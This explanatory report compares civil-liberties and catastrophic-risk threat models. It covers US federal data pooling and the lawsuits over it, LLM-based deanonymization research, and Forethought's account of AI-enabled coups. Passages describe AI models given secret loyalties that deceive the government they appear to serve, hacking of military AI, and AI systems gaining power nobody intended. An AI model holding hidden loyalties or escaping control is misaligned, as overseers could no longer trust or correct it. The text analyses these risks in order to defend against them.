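Catastrophic-risk organisations have called for a similar halt. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Like Bachelet, the signatories wanted proof of safety before use.

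The scientific condition is harder to meet for superintelligence. Laboratories can measure how often a facial recognition system makes mistakes, and whether it makes more with Black faces, because the system already exists. Nobody can test a superintelligence before building one, so scientists would have to rely on theory and experiments with weaker systems. They might disagree for decades. That will bother people who expect great benefits from the technology, though it may not bother those who want a permanent prohibition.

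Public support is a more serious point of disagreement. It makes sense as a condition for superintelligence, because everyone would share the risk, but much less sense for facial recognition, where most people may be happy for police to scan crowds while a minority bears most of the harm. Approval from most Hungarians would not have made it more acceptable to identify people at Pride. Digital-rights groups appeal to rights because majorities sometimes vote for surveillance, so they would have good reason to reject this condition in a moratorium on biometrics.

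The two halts would also need different kinds of verification. To check that police have stopped using facial recognition, auditors could inspect contracts, camera software and search logs, and courts could ask how officers identified a suspect. Such checks can fail, as the automatic alerts in New Orleans showed, but a violation in one city does not remove people's protection in others.

A halt to superintelligence could fail completely if a single company or government secretly broke it. Inspectors would therefore have to look for large AI projects in every country capable of running one, probably by tracking advanced chips and data centres. States would need to see more of what companies and other states are doing, whereas a halt to biometric mass surveillance would require the public to see more of what the state is doing. Digital-rights groups would want to know who else states could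 watch with the same inspection powers.

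## The pooling of US federal data from 2025 and what AI adds to it

US federal agencies hold tax returns, benefit claims, immigration files and personnel records on most people in the country. For about fifty years the law made it hard for one agency to use what another had collected. In 2025 the Trump administration began combining these records, and unions, voting-rights organisations and digital-rights groups sued to stop it. Most of this work has used ordinary database software. AI could make the combined records much more revealing, because it can also use material that databases handle badly, such as letters, emails and case notes.

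### Why agencies kept their records apart

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without written consent. One exception covers the agency's own employees who need the record for their work. Another covers any "routine use", meaning a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write and publish their own lists of routine uses, so this exception can be broad. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching. An agency that compares its files with another agency's to check benefit claims needs a written agreement, and it must normally verify a match before stopping anyone's payments.

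Tax records have stricter protection. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies unless they met stringent conditions, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Under section 6103 of the tax code, which contains these conditions, an agency investigating a crime must supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant.

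Agencies separate records by purpose partly for practical reasons. People are more willing to report their income honestly if they trust the tax office not to pass it on. Separation also limits how much a thief or a dishonest official can learn from any one system. But it can also mean that an agency keeps paying someone who has died or who is claiming the same benefit in another state. Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025) calls this separation a long-standing obstacle to accountability.

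### DOGE and the order on information silos

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025, and Elon Musk led it at first. By 6 March the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had given 20 people connected with DOGE access to at least 14 of its systems, which hold records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that nearly all the permissions were at administrator level, and that some of OPM's career database administrators temporarily lost their own.

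The government said DOGE needed the access to modernise old technology. But according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*, OPM's former chief information officer testified that the agency had granted some of it in case DOGE needed it later, and that OPM could fulfil a new request within minutes. If so, OPM had little reason to grant that access in advance. On 20 October 2026, in the suit EFF had helped bring, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act.

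More than a year after the events, OPM's own investigation found no evidence that DOGE staff had copied or exported the plaintiffs' data. The workers have therefore proved unlawful access but not misuse.

Executive Order 14243, which Trump signed on 20 March 2025, extended the same approach to the whole government. It directed agency heads to give federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and to let agencies combine them, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025). It also demanded data from every state programme that receives federal money, including any held in third-party databases. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) states its aims as reducing duplication and detecting overpayments and fraud. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) objected that the order went against good data security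 and served the administration's deportation goals.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the Privacy Act and section 6103 still applied. *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that December, would write the order into law.

There is little evidence yet that pooling data saves money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not corroborate DOGE's claimed savings. The Arizona Daily Star's *Supreme Court will hear DOGE transparency dispute* reports that DOGE had taken credit for leases cancelled before it existed. The audit covered DOGE's savings in general, though, and data sharing might catch fraud that agencies would otherwise miss.

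### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to help ICE find people it suspected of living in the country illegally. That summer ICE asked for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, less than 4%. This figure does not measure how many people ICE found at those addresses.

The IRS did little to check the requests. Its procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that the IRS processed entries such as "unknown address" and that ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million requests.

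On 8 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a block on the procedure. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges called the administration's argument that the block hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". ICE may still request a suspect's records if it meets the conditions in section 6103. The decision therefore protects the distinction between targeted and mass surveillance, though it places the burden on ICE to justify its requests.

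### Citizenship checks and voter rolls

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) in 1986 to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election officials later used it to check individual voters who had become citizens. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload entire voter rolls. States ran tens of millions of voter records through SAVE, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

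A coalition including the League of Women Voters and EPIC sued, and a federal judge blocked the new version of SAVE in June 2026. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals refused to lift the block in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), and criticised the government for raising its central arguments only after it had lost. *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders* (Smith, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, arguing that SAVE gave states information about people the states had already identified and did not hand over Social Security numbers. On 25 September, the Supreme Court let the government use the system again because the block also prevented checks on individual voters that federal law allows shortly before an election.

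SAVE's results are mixed. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder* cites an investigation that found SAVE had wrongly flagged at least 87 people in Texas as noncitizens. The official in charge said the system could not always find the latest citizenship information. But SAVE has helped Utah, Georgia and an Arizona county audit their voter rolls, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*. The article presents the ruling's effect on elections as a smaller concern than whether the federal government should have a citizenship database at all, a question that has long troubled scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute.

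The Justice Department also wanted the voter rolls for itself, and from September 2025 it sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for unredacted copies. Judges have thrown out the vast majority of these suits, according to ProPublica's *Devoid of Any Factual Basis*, and eight of the judges in the 26 decided cases were Trump appointees. In October 2026 another judge struck down the department's policy of checking rolls against immigration databases. Her ruling also covers the rolls that some states had handed over voluntarily, according to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026).

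That same month, the Justice Department gave California a list of about 20,000 likely noncitizens and demanded that election officials set those people's ballots aside. DHS had built the list from a public copy of the state's voter roll, government records and data from LexisNexis, a company that sells personal information, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump loses appeals over California ballots, Homeland Security operations* (2026). So the data broker loophole may matter here too. Federal prosecutors warned that officials who processed noncitizens' ballots could face charges. The administration argued that illegal votes dilute citizens' votes, and one appeals judge, Patrick Bumatay, would have granted what he considered a limited request.

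The list was a poor basis for setting ballots aside. KJZZ's *The Supreme Court rejects a DOJ push to separate California ballots* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42% of the names were not on the current roll and that others belonged to naturalised citizens. The courts refused to make California separate the ballots.

### Palantir's software

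Palantir, an American data-analysis company, sells software that connects an organisation's databases so that staff can search them together. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking who has left the country. The New York Times reported the following month that at least four agencies were using Foundry, one of Palantir's main products, and that the company had received more than $113 million from the federal government since Trump took office.

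Palantir denied that it was building a master database of Americans. Even if this is true, an official with the right permissions could search records in separate systems all at once. Those permissions then matter more than where the data is stored, and officials can change them quickly. Shared software also makes it easier for a later administration to connect agencies that this one has left unconnected.

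### Where the lawsuits stand

Two further suits concern DOGE's access. In June 2026 a Maryland judge upheld her order for an inquiry into whether DOGE had disobeyed her instructions to stop using Social Security data (Law360, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*). A proposed class action over federal employees' data survived another challenge in August (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*). The judge who ruled on the voter rolls in October refused to pause her ruling (Berg, 2026, *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*), and a voter-roll appeal is pending in the Third Circuit (Santoni, 2026, *Pa. Election Chief Asks 3rd Circ. To Deny Feds Voter Info*). The California case ended on 23 November (The News International, *US appeals court ends legal fight over 20,000 California election ballots*).

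| Dispute | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OPM records and DOGE | Access unlawful; the judge has still to choose a remedy, and the workers want any extracted data deleted |
| Social Security records and DOGE | Suit continues |
| IRS addresses for ICE | Procedure blocked; ICE can still make requests that comply with the tax code |
| SAVE | In use while the appeal continues |
| Suits for state voter rolls | Most dismissed; Pennsylvania's case is on appeal |
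| Policy of checking voter rolls | Struck down; the government is appealing |
| California ballots | Over; the government dropped its case after the election |

The plaintiffs have won most of these rulings, but usually after agencies had shared the data. The IRS had already sent ICE more than 47,000 addresses, and a court order cannot undo what ICE agents learned from them.

### What AI adds to database matching

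None of the matching described so far needs AI. If two files both contain Social Security numbers, a computer only has to look for the same number in each. Without a shared number, it can compare names, birth dates and addresses, giving more weight to agreements that are unlikely to happen by chance. A birth date alone is not enough, because in a file of a million adults whose ages are spread over 55 years, about 50 people share any given date (1,000,000 ÷ 20,075 days). Adding a full name usually rules out most of them. Statisticians have compared records this way for decades, but the method works badly when the records are wrong or out of date.

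AI language models can also link records that have no such fields in common. They can read a caseworker's notes or a series of online posts and pick out a person's town, profession, illnesses and opinions. Other software can then compare these details with a database of known people. Someone who never gives her name may still mention enough facts to be identified.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can identify the people behind online profiles. The first experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. Each attempt cost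 between $1 and $4.

The researchers also tested the agent on people whose identities were already hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and apparently named nine correctly, although the researchers could not be certain of every match.

For larger groups, they built a system with four steps. A language model first extracts identifying details from a person's posts. The system then turns these details into a vector, much as facial recognition software does with a face, and finds the most similar candidates. A stronger model compares the best candidates. Finally, the system scores its confidence and makes no guess if the score is too low.

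The researchers used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system identified 45.1% of the people when the threshold was set so that 99% of its guesses were right. An older method, which compared lists of employers, schools and skills, identified 0.1%. The system identified a much smaller share of people when they revealed less. Among 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, it identified 2.8% at the same accuracy. At 90% accuracy, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

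The researchers acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, but argue that the rate of false guesses should still carry over to real targets. As with live facial recognition, even a low rate can produce more wrong names than correct ones when few of the accounts have a match. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 have a match, and the system finds 45% of those but wrongly names someone for 0.5% of the 99,000 without one. It would produce 450 correct names and 495 wrong ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the errors. On Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues calculated that the system could keep 90% of its guesses correct even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the people it could have found.

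### The cost of reading a million people's messages

The price of AI shows how far staffing limits have weakened. If a person sends and receives 100 text messages a day, averaging 15 words each, that comes to 547,500 words a year, or about 730,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. If the model reads one month of messages at a time and writes a 1,000-token report on each month, the reports add 12,000 tokens.

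In early 2026, OpenAI charged $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written for GPT-5 mini, a small model. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, then its strongest model. The comparison here is with a human analyst who reads 250 words a minute and is paid $50 an hour.

| Reader | One person's year | A million people's year |
|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | $1,825 (36.5 hours) | $1.8 billion |
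| Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.95 | $4.0 million |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.21 | $207,000 |

Human analysts would need about 20,000 people working full time for a year. With the small model, reports on all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $56 million, less than ICE set aside for phone-extraction tools. These sums leave out storage, extra tokens for reasoning, and the staff needed to check the reports. Prices also change often, but even if they rose a hundredfold, the small model would cost only about $21 per person, compared with $1,825 for the analyst.

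An agency would still have to obtain the messages, and the law limits that. Section 702 collection and seized phones already supply some. In this example, cost is no longer a second barrier, so legal limits on access matter more.

### Documented and feared uses of AI

Public records and news reports document some federal uses of AI on personal or official records. The DHS inventory that lists Mobile Fortify also lists a Palantir service that uses a language model to summarise and translate tips sent to ICE. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used AI to flag Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The software read only the beginning of each contract and badly overstated the value of many of them.

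Other claims are less certain. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to search workers' communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but this did not directly address the alleged searches.

There is no public evidence that a federal agency has used language models to link the pooled records as a whole or to unmask anonymous critics. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could identify dissidents and journalists this way, but their experiments show only that the method works. The rulings on OPM, the IRS and SAVE concern access and matching, and none depends on AI. But the Pentagon's request for AI analysis of commercial data, which became part of its dispute with Anthropic in 2026, shows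 that officials are interested in a similar use of AI.

Secrecy makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret. The administration maintains that DOGE is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the main public-records law. The Supreme Court will probably hear arguments in early 2027 on how much DOGE must disclose while judges decide whether the law applies to it, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid*.

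### Why pooled data concerns both movements

Digital-rights groups believe the harm has already happened. DOGE staff had access to workers' files they had no legitimate need to see, and the IRS gave ICE addresses it should have kept confidential. A naturalised citizen in California could have lost her vote because of an old record, whether or not the software used AI.

Catastrophic-risk organisations also have reason to worry about these databases. A group trying to seize or keep power would want to know who its opponents are, where they live and which officials might resist, and records gathered to detect overpayments could help with all three. AI would let a small group search the records without thousands of analysts. The OPM case involved only 20 people, and some of the career staff who normally controlled the systems lost their access.

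The California dispute is the closest the two concerns have come to meeting. Federal officials used a combined list to challenge votes just before an election and threatened local officials with prosecution. The local officials refused, and the courts supported them. This is good evidence that the existing checks can work, and someone who trusts those checks may see the dispute as an ordinary legal defeat for the government. But the checks depended on county employees and judges who were willing to say no, and a government that had already replaced them could also ignore the Privacy Act.

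If records were kept apart, that government could still combine them once in power, but doing so would take time and require help from staff at many agencies, some of whom might object. It would need much less time and help if it inherited connected systems.

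## The 2025 account of how a small group could seize power with AI

The fear that surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent is older than modern AI. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether a future totalitarian state might outlast those of the twentieth century. While working on the chapter, he observed in a post for Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

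New technology might remove this weakness. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, summarises Caplan's reasons. Better surveillance and behavioural engineering would help a regime control its people, and longer-lived leaders would delay succession. A world government would also have no rival regimes. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which is an awkward point for some AI safety proposals.

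In 2008 a surveillance state still needed many people to watch, report and make arrests. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that advanced AI could do this work and that of soldiers.

### Why coups have needed other people

Armies and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but mature democracies rarely have them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, and if there is a struggle they want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce victory, or call the generals together, declare that everyone in the room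 has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects.

Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough to seize power if the other soldiers all believe their colleagues have changed sides, but those other soldiers must at least stand aside. American soldiers expect one another to obey the Constitution, so few of them would believe an announcement that their colleagues had changed sides. Plotters also need civilians to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed.

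A head of state can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nothing can check him. This is an executive coup, and Davidson's main example is Venezuela. The leader may not need military force, but he needs officials who will carry out his orders, and he has to give them a justification they can accept.

Sufficiently advanced AI could make most of these people unnecessary, and their refusal would then matter much less.

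### Three risk factors

An AI workforce might obey the head of an institution personally. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because many people will want AI systems to follow the law. But leaders have an incentive to demand obedient systems and some authority to do so, and in a war few people would delay deployment to argue about it. The rules are also hard to write. In one of the report's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow an army of robots that simply obeyed the president, although he thought this would go against the intention of the Constitution.

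AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A system would appear to serve the government that bought it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought called this deception basic and easy to detect. It could become much harder to detect once AI systems developed new models themselves. An executive could then order one generation of models to make the next one loyal to him, with no human colleagues to notice.

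The third risk factor is exclusive access to the AI capabilities most useful for a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Rising costs could leave only one or two developers, and a company whose AI improved itself could pull far ahead of the others. Inside that company, ordinary employees might lose access to the strongest models for security reasons while the chief executive kept it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or billions of AI workers. This assumes that an AI system can match a human expert with no more computation than a human brain uses. If it needs a thousand times more, the number of workers would be a thousand times smaller.

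### Six routes to power

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI and two that resemble older kinds of coup.

The simplest route starts with a flawed chain of command. Tension with a rival country leads the army to deploy robots quickly, and the president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Critics object that he could use them to stage a coup, but he wins the argument. He then starts to ignore the courts and the legislature. When people protest, he sends robots to clear the streets, and he dismisses or jails officials who resist. Davidson told AXRP that such a president would probably use no more force than necessary, because restraint would help him look legitimate. He would also not need brilliant advice from an AI system.

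A company executive would have to work in secret. He would replace his researchers with obedient AI systems and have them build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. If the company were far ahead of its rivals, the army would use its models to design weapons, and nobody outside the company would have the expertise to find the hidden loyalty. The weapons would eventually follow his orders instead of the army's. Davidson sees large obstacles to this plan. Someone might later invent a better test for secret loyalties and find one in a surviving old copy of the model. An automated army would also consist of hundreds of different systems, and making all of them secretly controllable might be too hard.

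A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could find flaws in many military systems at once, disable some of them and take control of others, even if it had no influence over how they were built. This is easier if a single company's AI designed most of the systems and reused the same software. In Forethought's scenario, a president hacks the military's systems after the legislature opposes him, and then imposes martial law.

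The fourth military route works even if the army has no autonomous weapons. A company automates its own research and then most other work, earns trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of small drones to attack political and military leaders. Building a private army today would take so many workers that the government would find out, but using robots removes the risk that workers will talk to journalists.

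Plotters could also use AI advice to stage a more traditional military coup. If officers came to depend on one AI system for strategy, plotters could hack it to tell them all at the same moment that the army supports the coup. The system would serve the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station, and it could also give each officer the message privately.

In the last route, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help his party win elections by a landslide, to watch the population and to prosecute opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually he replaces the legislature.

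### Where surveillance enters

Only the last of these scenarios explicitly includes surveillance, which comes before the final seizure of power. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers to watch more people and enforce minor laws against his critics, all of which could be legal at first.

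Human officials can also refuse to take part. Davidson told AXRP that people with ethical standards do not want to support "really awful surveillance", whereas AI systems would follow such instructions far more readily. He also doubted that AI companies could easily train their models to refuse, because the work of a surveillance state consists of many narrow tasks that look innocent on their own, such as translating a letter or matching two addresses.

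The coups that depend on robots or hacking could in principle succeed without surveillance of the public, although it would still help the plotters. Digital-rights groups therefore have the most reason to care about the executive coup, which also has the clearest historical precedents. Davidson cited Hungary as a recent example of a democracy whose leader had gradually removed checks on his power.

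### Safeguards for developers and governments

Forethought recommends rules against using AI for a coup, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people a say. Civil-liberties lawyers would recognise many of these safeguards, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Who would adopt it | Familiar legal idea |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Developers, in the rules they train models to follow; governments, in contracts | Rule of law |
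| No one person commands enough military AI for a coup; orders may need several officials' approval, with a possible court veto | Governments | Separation of powers |
| Government AI does not serve a party's interests | Governments | Political neutrality of public officials |
| Outside experts examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties | Developers; governments could require it | Independent audit |
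| Legislators from all major parties learn what the strongest systems can do | Developers and governments | Legislative oversight |
| Military AI comes from several independent developers | Governments | Multiple suppliers |
| Employees can report wrongdoing safely | Developers and governments | Whistleblower protection |
| Security that even the chief executive cannot bypass, including a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has altered a model | Developers | No close equivalent |

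Having several suppliers would keep prices down and also make it harder to seize power. Davidson suggested to AXRP that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. Two developers could also check each other's models for secret loyalties, which is a reason to prefer several regulated companies to one national project. He thought a very carefully designed national project could still be safer than the present arrangements, because these do so little to constrain company executives or the president.

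Requiring AI systems to obey the law is a complicated rule. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, which an army of law-abiding robots might have prevented. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. An automated army would respond in some way if, say, California declared independence, even if nobody had deliberately chosen that response. He suggested that AI systems might predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That would stop judges from using the robots to take power, but someone would still have to decide what good faith means.

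Another safeguard would involve monitoring users. Forethought wants developers to log how people use powerful models and to review the logs for signs of a plot, because a single request may look harmless. It also suggests that AI systems could alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Digital-rights groups want this kind of scrutiny for people in power, such as generals and company executives. But monitoring every customer would create a record of what millions of people had asked about politics, which the government could demand or buy.

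A leader determined to seize power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that many people would take power only if it were easy. The first point is less persuasive, because a government that is both a company's largest customer and its regulator can put a great deal of pressure on it to change the terms.

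### Davidson's estimate

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". His estimate for AI systems themselves taking over was roughly the same. He thought some of the necessary conditions were fairly likely, such as a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, or that the plan would work.

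To turn this into a number, he supposed two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each. These multiply to 16%, not 10%, and he gave no evidence for either figure. He wondered aloud whether the total should be higher, because a president and a company would each have a separate route to power. He gave no date by which the coup would happen. The estimate shows that a researcher who has studied the subject takes it seriously, but it is too weak for comparing this risk with others.

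### Hadshar's slower route

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar's earlier work with Davidson and Finnveden described seizures of power. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she also describes how economic forces and damage to public understanding could concentrate power.

Her economic argument starts from governments' need for productive citizens. Healthy, contented people work more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Rich people would also find it easier to turn money into power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, who all had to be found, trained and persuaded to help. Someone with enough computing power could instead run more copies of an AI system.

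Meanwhile, people might find it harder to see what was happening. Companies would have reasons to keep their plans secret, and events might move too fast to follow without AI advice. That advice could favour the company that supplied it, even if nobody intended it to. Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that she worried about journalists and the Supreme Court as well as ordinary voters, because they too might have to rely on AI to filter information.

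Qureshi asked why Americans would give up political rights that their predecessors had fought for. Hadshar did not expect them to lose the right to vote. In the future she described, biased AI systems help party insiders choose candidates who approve of the technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. People do not complain, because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and they influence what everyone believes.

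This would be harder to oppose than a coup because it might not involve anything illegal. It is also harder to test as a prediction, because companies already influence candidates and public opinion, and it is not obvious how to tell when ordinary lobbying has become a seizure of power. Hadshar regards public understanding as the least studied part of her argument.

If power did become this concentrated, the change could last. 80,000 Hours notes that AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after his death, which would solve the succession problem that weakened the regimes Caplan wrote about. People whose work was no longer valuable could not threaten to withhold it, and a single global power would have no rivals to defeat it. Such a ruler might treat people well, since he would no longer need to torture dissidents to stay in power. Hadshar does not find this very reassuring, because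 a ruler who cannot lose power has no reason to keep his promises.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the necessary AI may never exist. AI might be only modestly better than people at persuasion and strategy, or competition might give everyone similar systems. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the date for automating all human occupations was 2116. The questions differ, but the 69-year gap suggests that neither date is very reliable. Davidson told AXRP that experiments on AI persuasion had surprised him, though he was describing them from memory. He expected strategic planning to take longer, because it is harder to train AI on the results of political decisions than on computer code.

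Forethought replies that preparations must begin before the technology arrives, because AI might acquire several of these abilities at about the same time. This is a good argument for modest measures such as audits and whistleblower protection, which would be useful even if the predictions were wrong, but a much weaker one for anything that limits people's freedom now.

Others expect institutions to adapt. Politicians, courts, journalists and rival companies stand to lose if a small group takes control, and they would have AI systems of their own. A plotter might also hesitate to rely on an AI system that could turn against him. Hadshar accepts that society may adjust without special effort, but she told Qureshi that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. The lawsuits over pooled federal data support both sides, because the courts mostly ruled against the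 government but often too late to stop the sharing.

Talking about the danger could also make it worse. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that publicity may give ambitious people ideas, or lead rivals to seize power first because they believe everyone else is about to. Hadshar therefore favours work that a plotter could not easily use, such as audits, over detailed descriptions of how a coup might happen. The 2025 report contains several such descriptions. Describing the plan to make robots obey the president probably reveals little, since Davidson called that strategy "quite obvious", but describing secret loyalties may reveal more.

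Safeguards against one group seizing power can also make it easier for another. More government oversight makes a coup by a company less likely, but it gives officials more control over AI. Hadshar told Qureshi that even audits have this problem, because a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if a president misused them, and an audit would find it.

To address the problem of publicity, Davidson suggests talking about coups less often. He told AXRP that the word sounds extreme and seems to accuse particular people, and that it is often better to speak of checks and balances or the rule of law. Digital-rights groups already argue in these terms when they call for agencies to get a judge's permission before reading someone's messages.

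## Where the threat models meet and where they part

Digital-rights groups and catastrophic-risk organisations can both call for checks and balances while worrying about different actors. Civil-liberties lawyers usually want checks on government agencies. Forethought wants them on company executives as well. Many AI safety researchers worry most about AI systems themselves, which might gain power nobody meant to give them.

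The table compares these threats under short names. State abuse means that a government uses surveillance to violate people's rights. Entrenchment means that a developer or political leader uses AI to take power and keep it. Loss of control means that AI systems gain power no person intended them to have.

| | State abuse | Entrenchment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Police, intelligence and immigration agencies | A head of state, a company executive or a small group around one of them | AI systems, with no human plotter |
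| Means | Face searches, spyware, bought or pooled records | Obedient AI workers and weapons, secret loyalties, surveillance of opponents | Unauthorised actions by AI agents, or the gradual replacement of people in work and government |
| Victims | The people watched, often protesters, migrants and journalists | Everyone outside the ruling group | Possibly everyone, including the systems' owners |
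| Time scale | Now | Unknown; most routes need more capable AI | Unauthorised actions now; gradual replacement over a much longer period |
| Evidence | Court rulings, forensic tests, known wrongful arrests | Past coups and dictatorships, and data from China on part of the process; no known AI-enabled coup | Documented hacking incidents; for gradual replacement, mostly economic argument and historical comparison |
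| Usual remedy | Warrants, bans, limits on sharing data | Divided control of AI, audits for secret loyalties | Safety testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can reach |

The evidence is strongest for state abuse, but the other two threats could do more harm. Which threat seems most urgent therefore depends partly on how much someone trusts predictions about future AI.

### Surveillance and unrest in China

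If state abuse leads to entrenchment, we would expect governments to buy surveillance technology when people challenge them, and the technology to make later challenges rarer. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions in China.

The study used news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts. Police and other security bodies had awarded 28,023 of those contracts to facial recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

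The researchers followed each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local economic shock, might have caused both. The researchers therefore predicted each prefecture's unrest from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day and from the local weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials cannot control. They then measured how purchases responded to the predicted unrest alone. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

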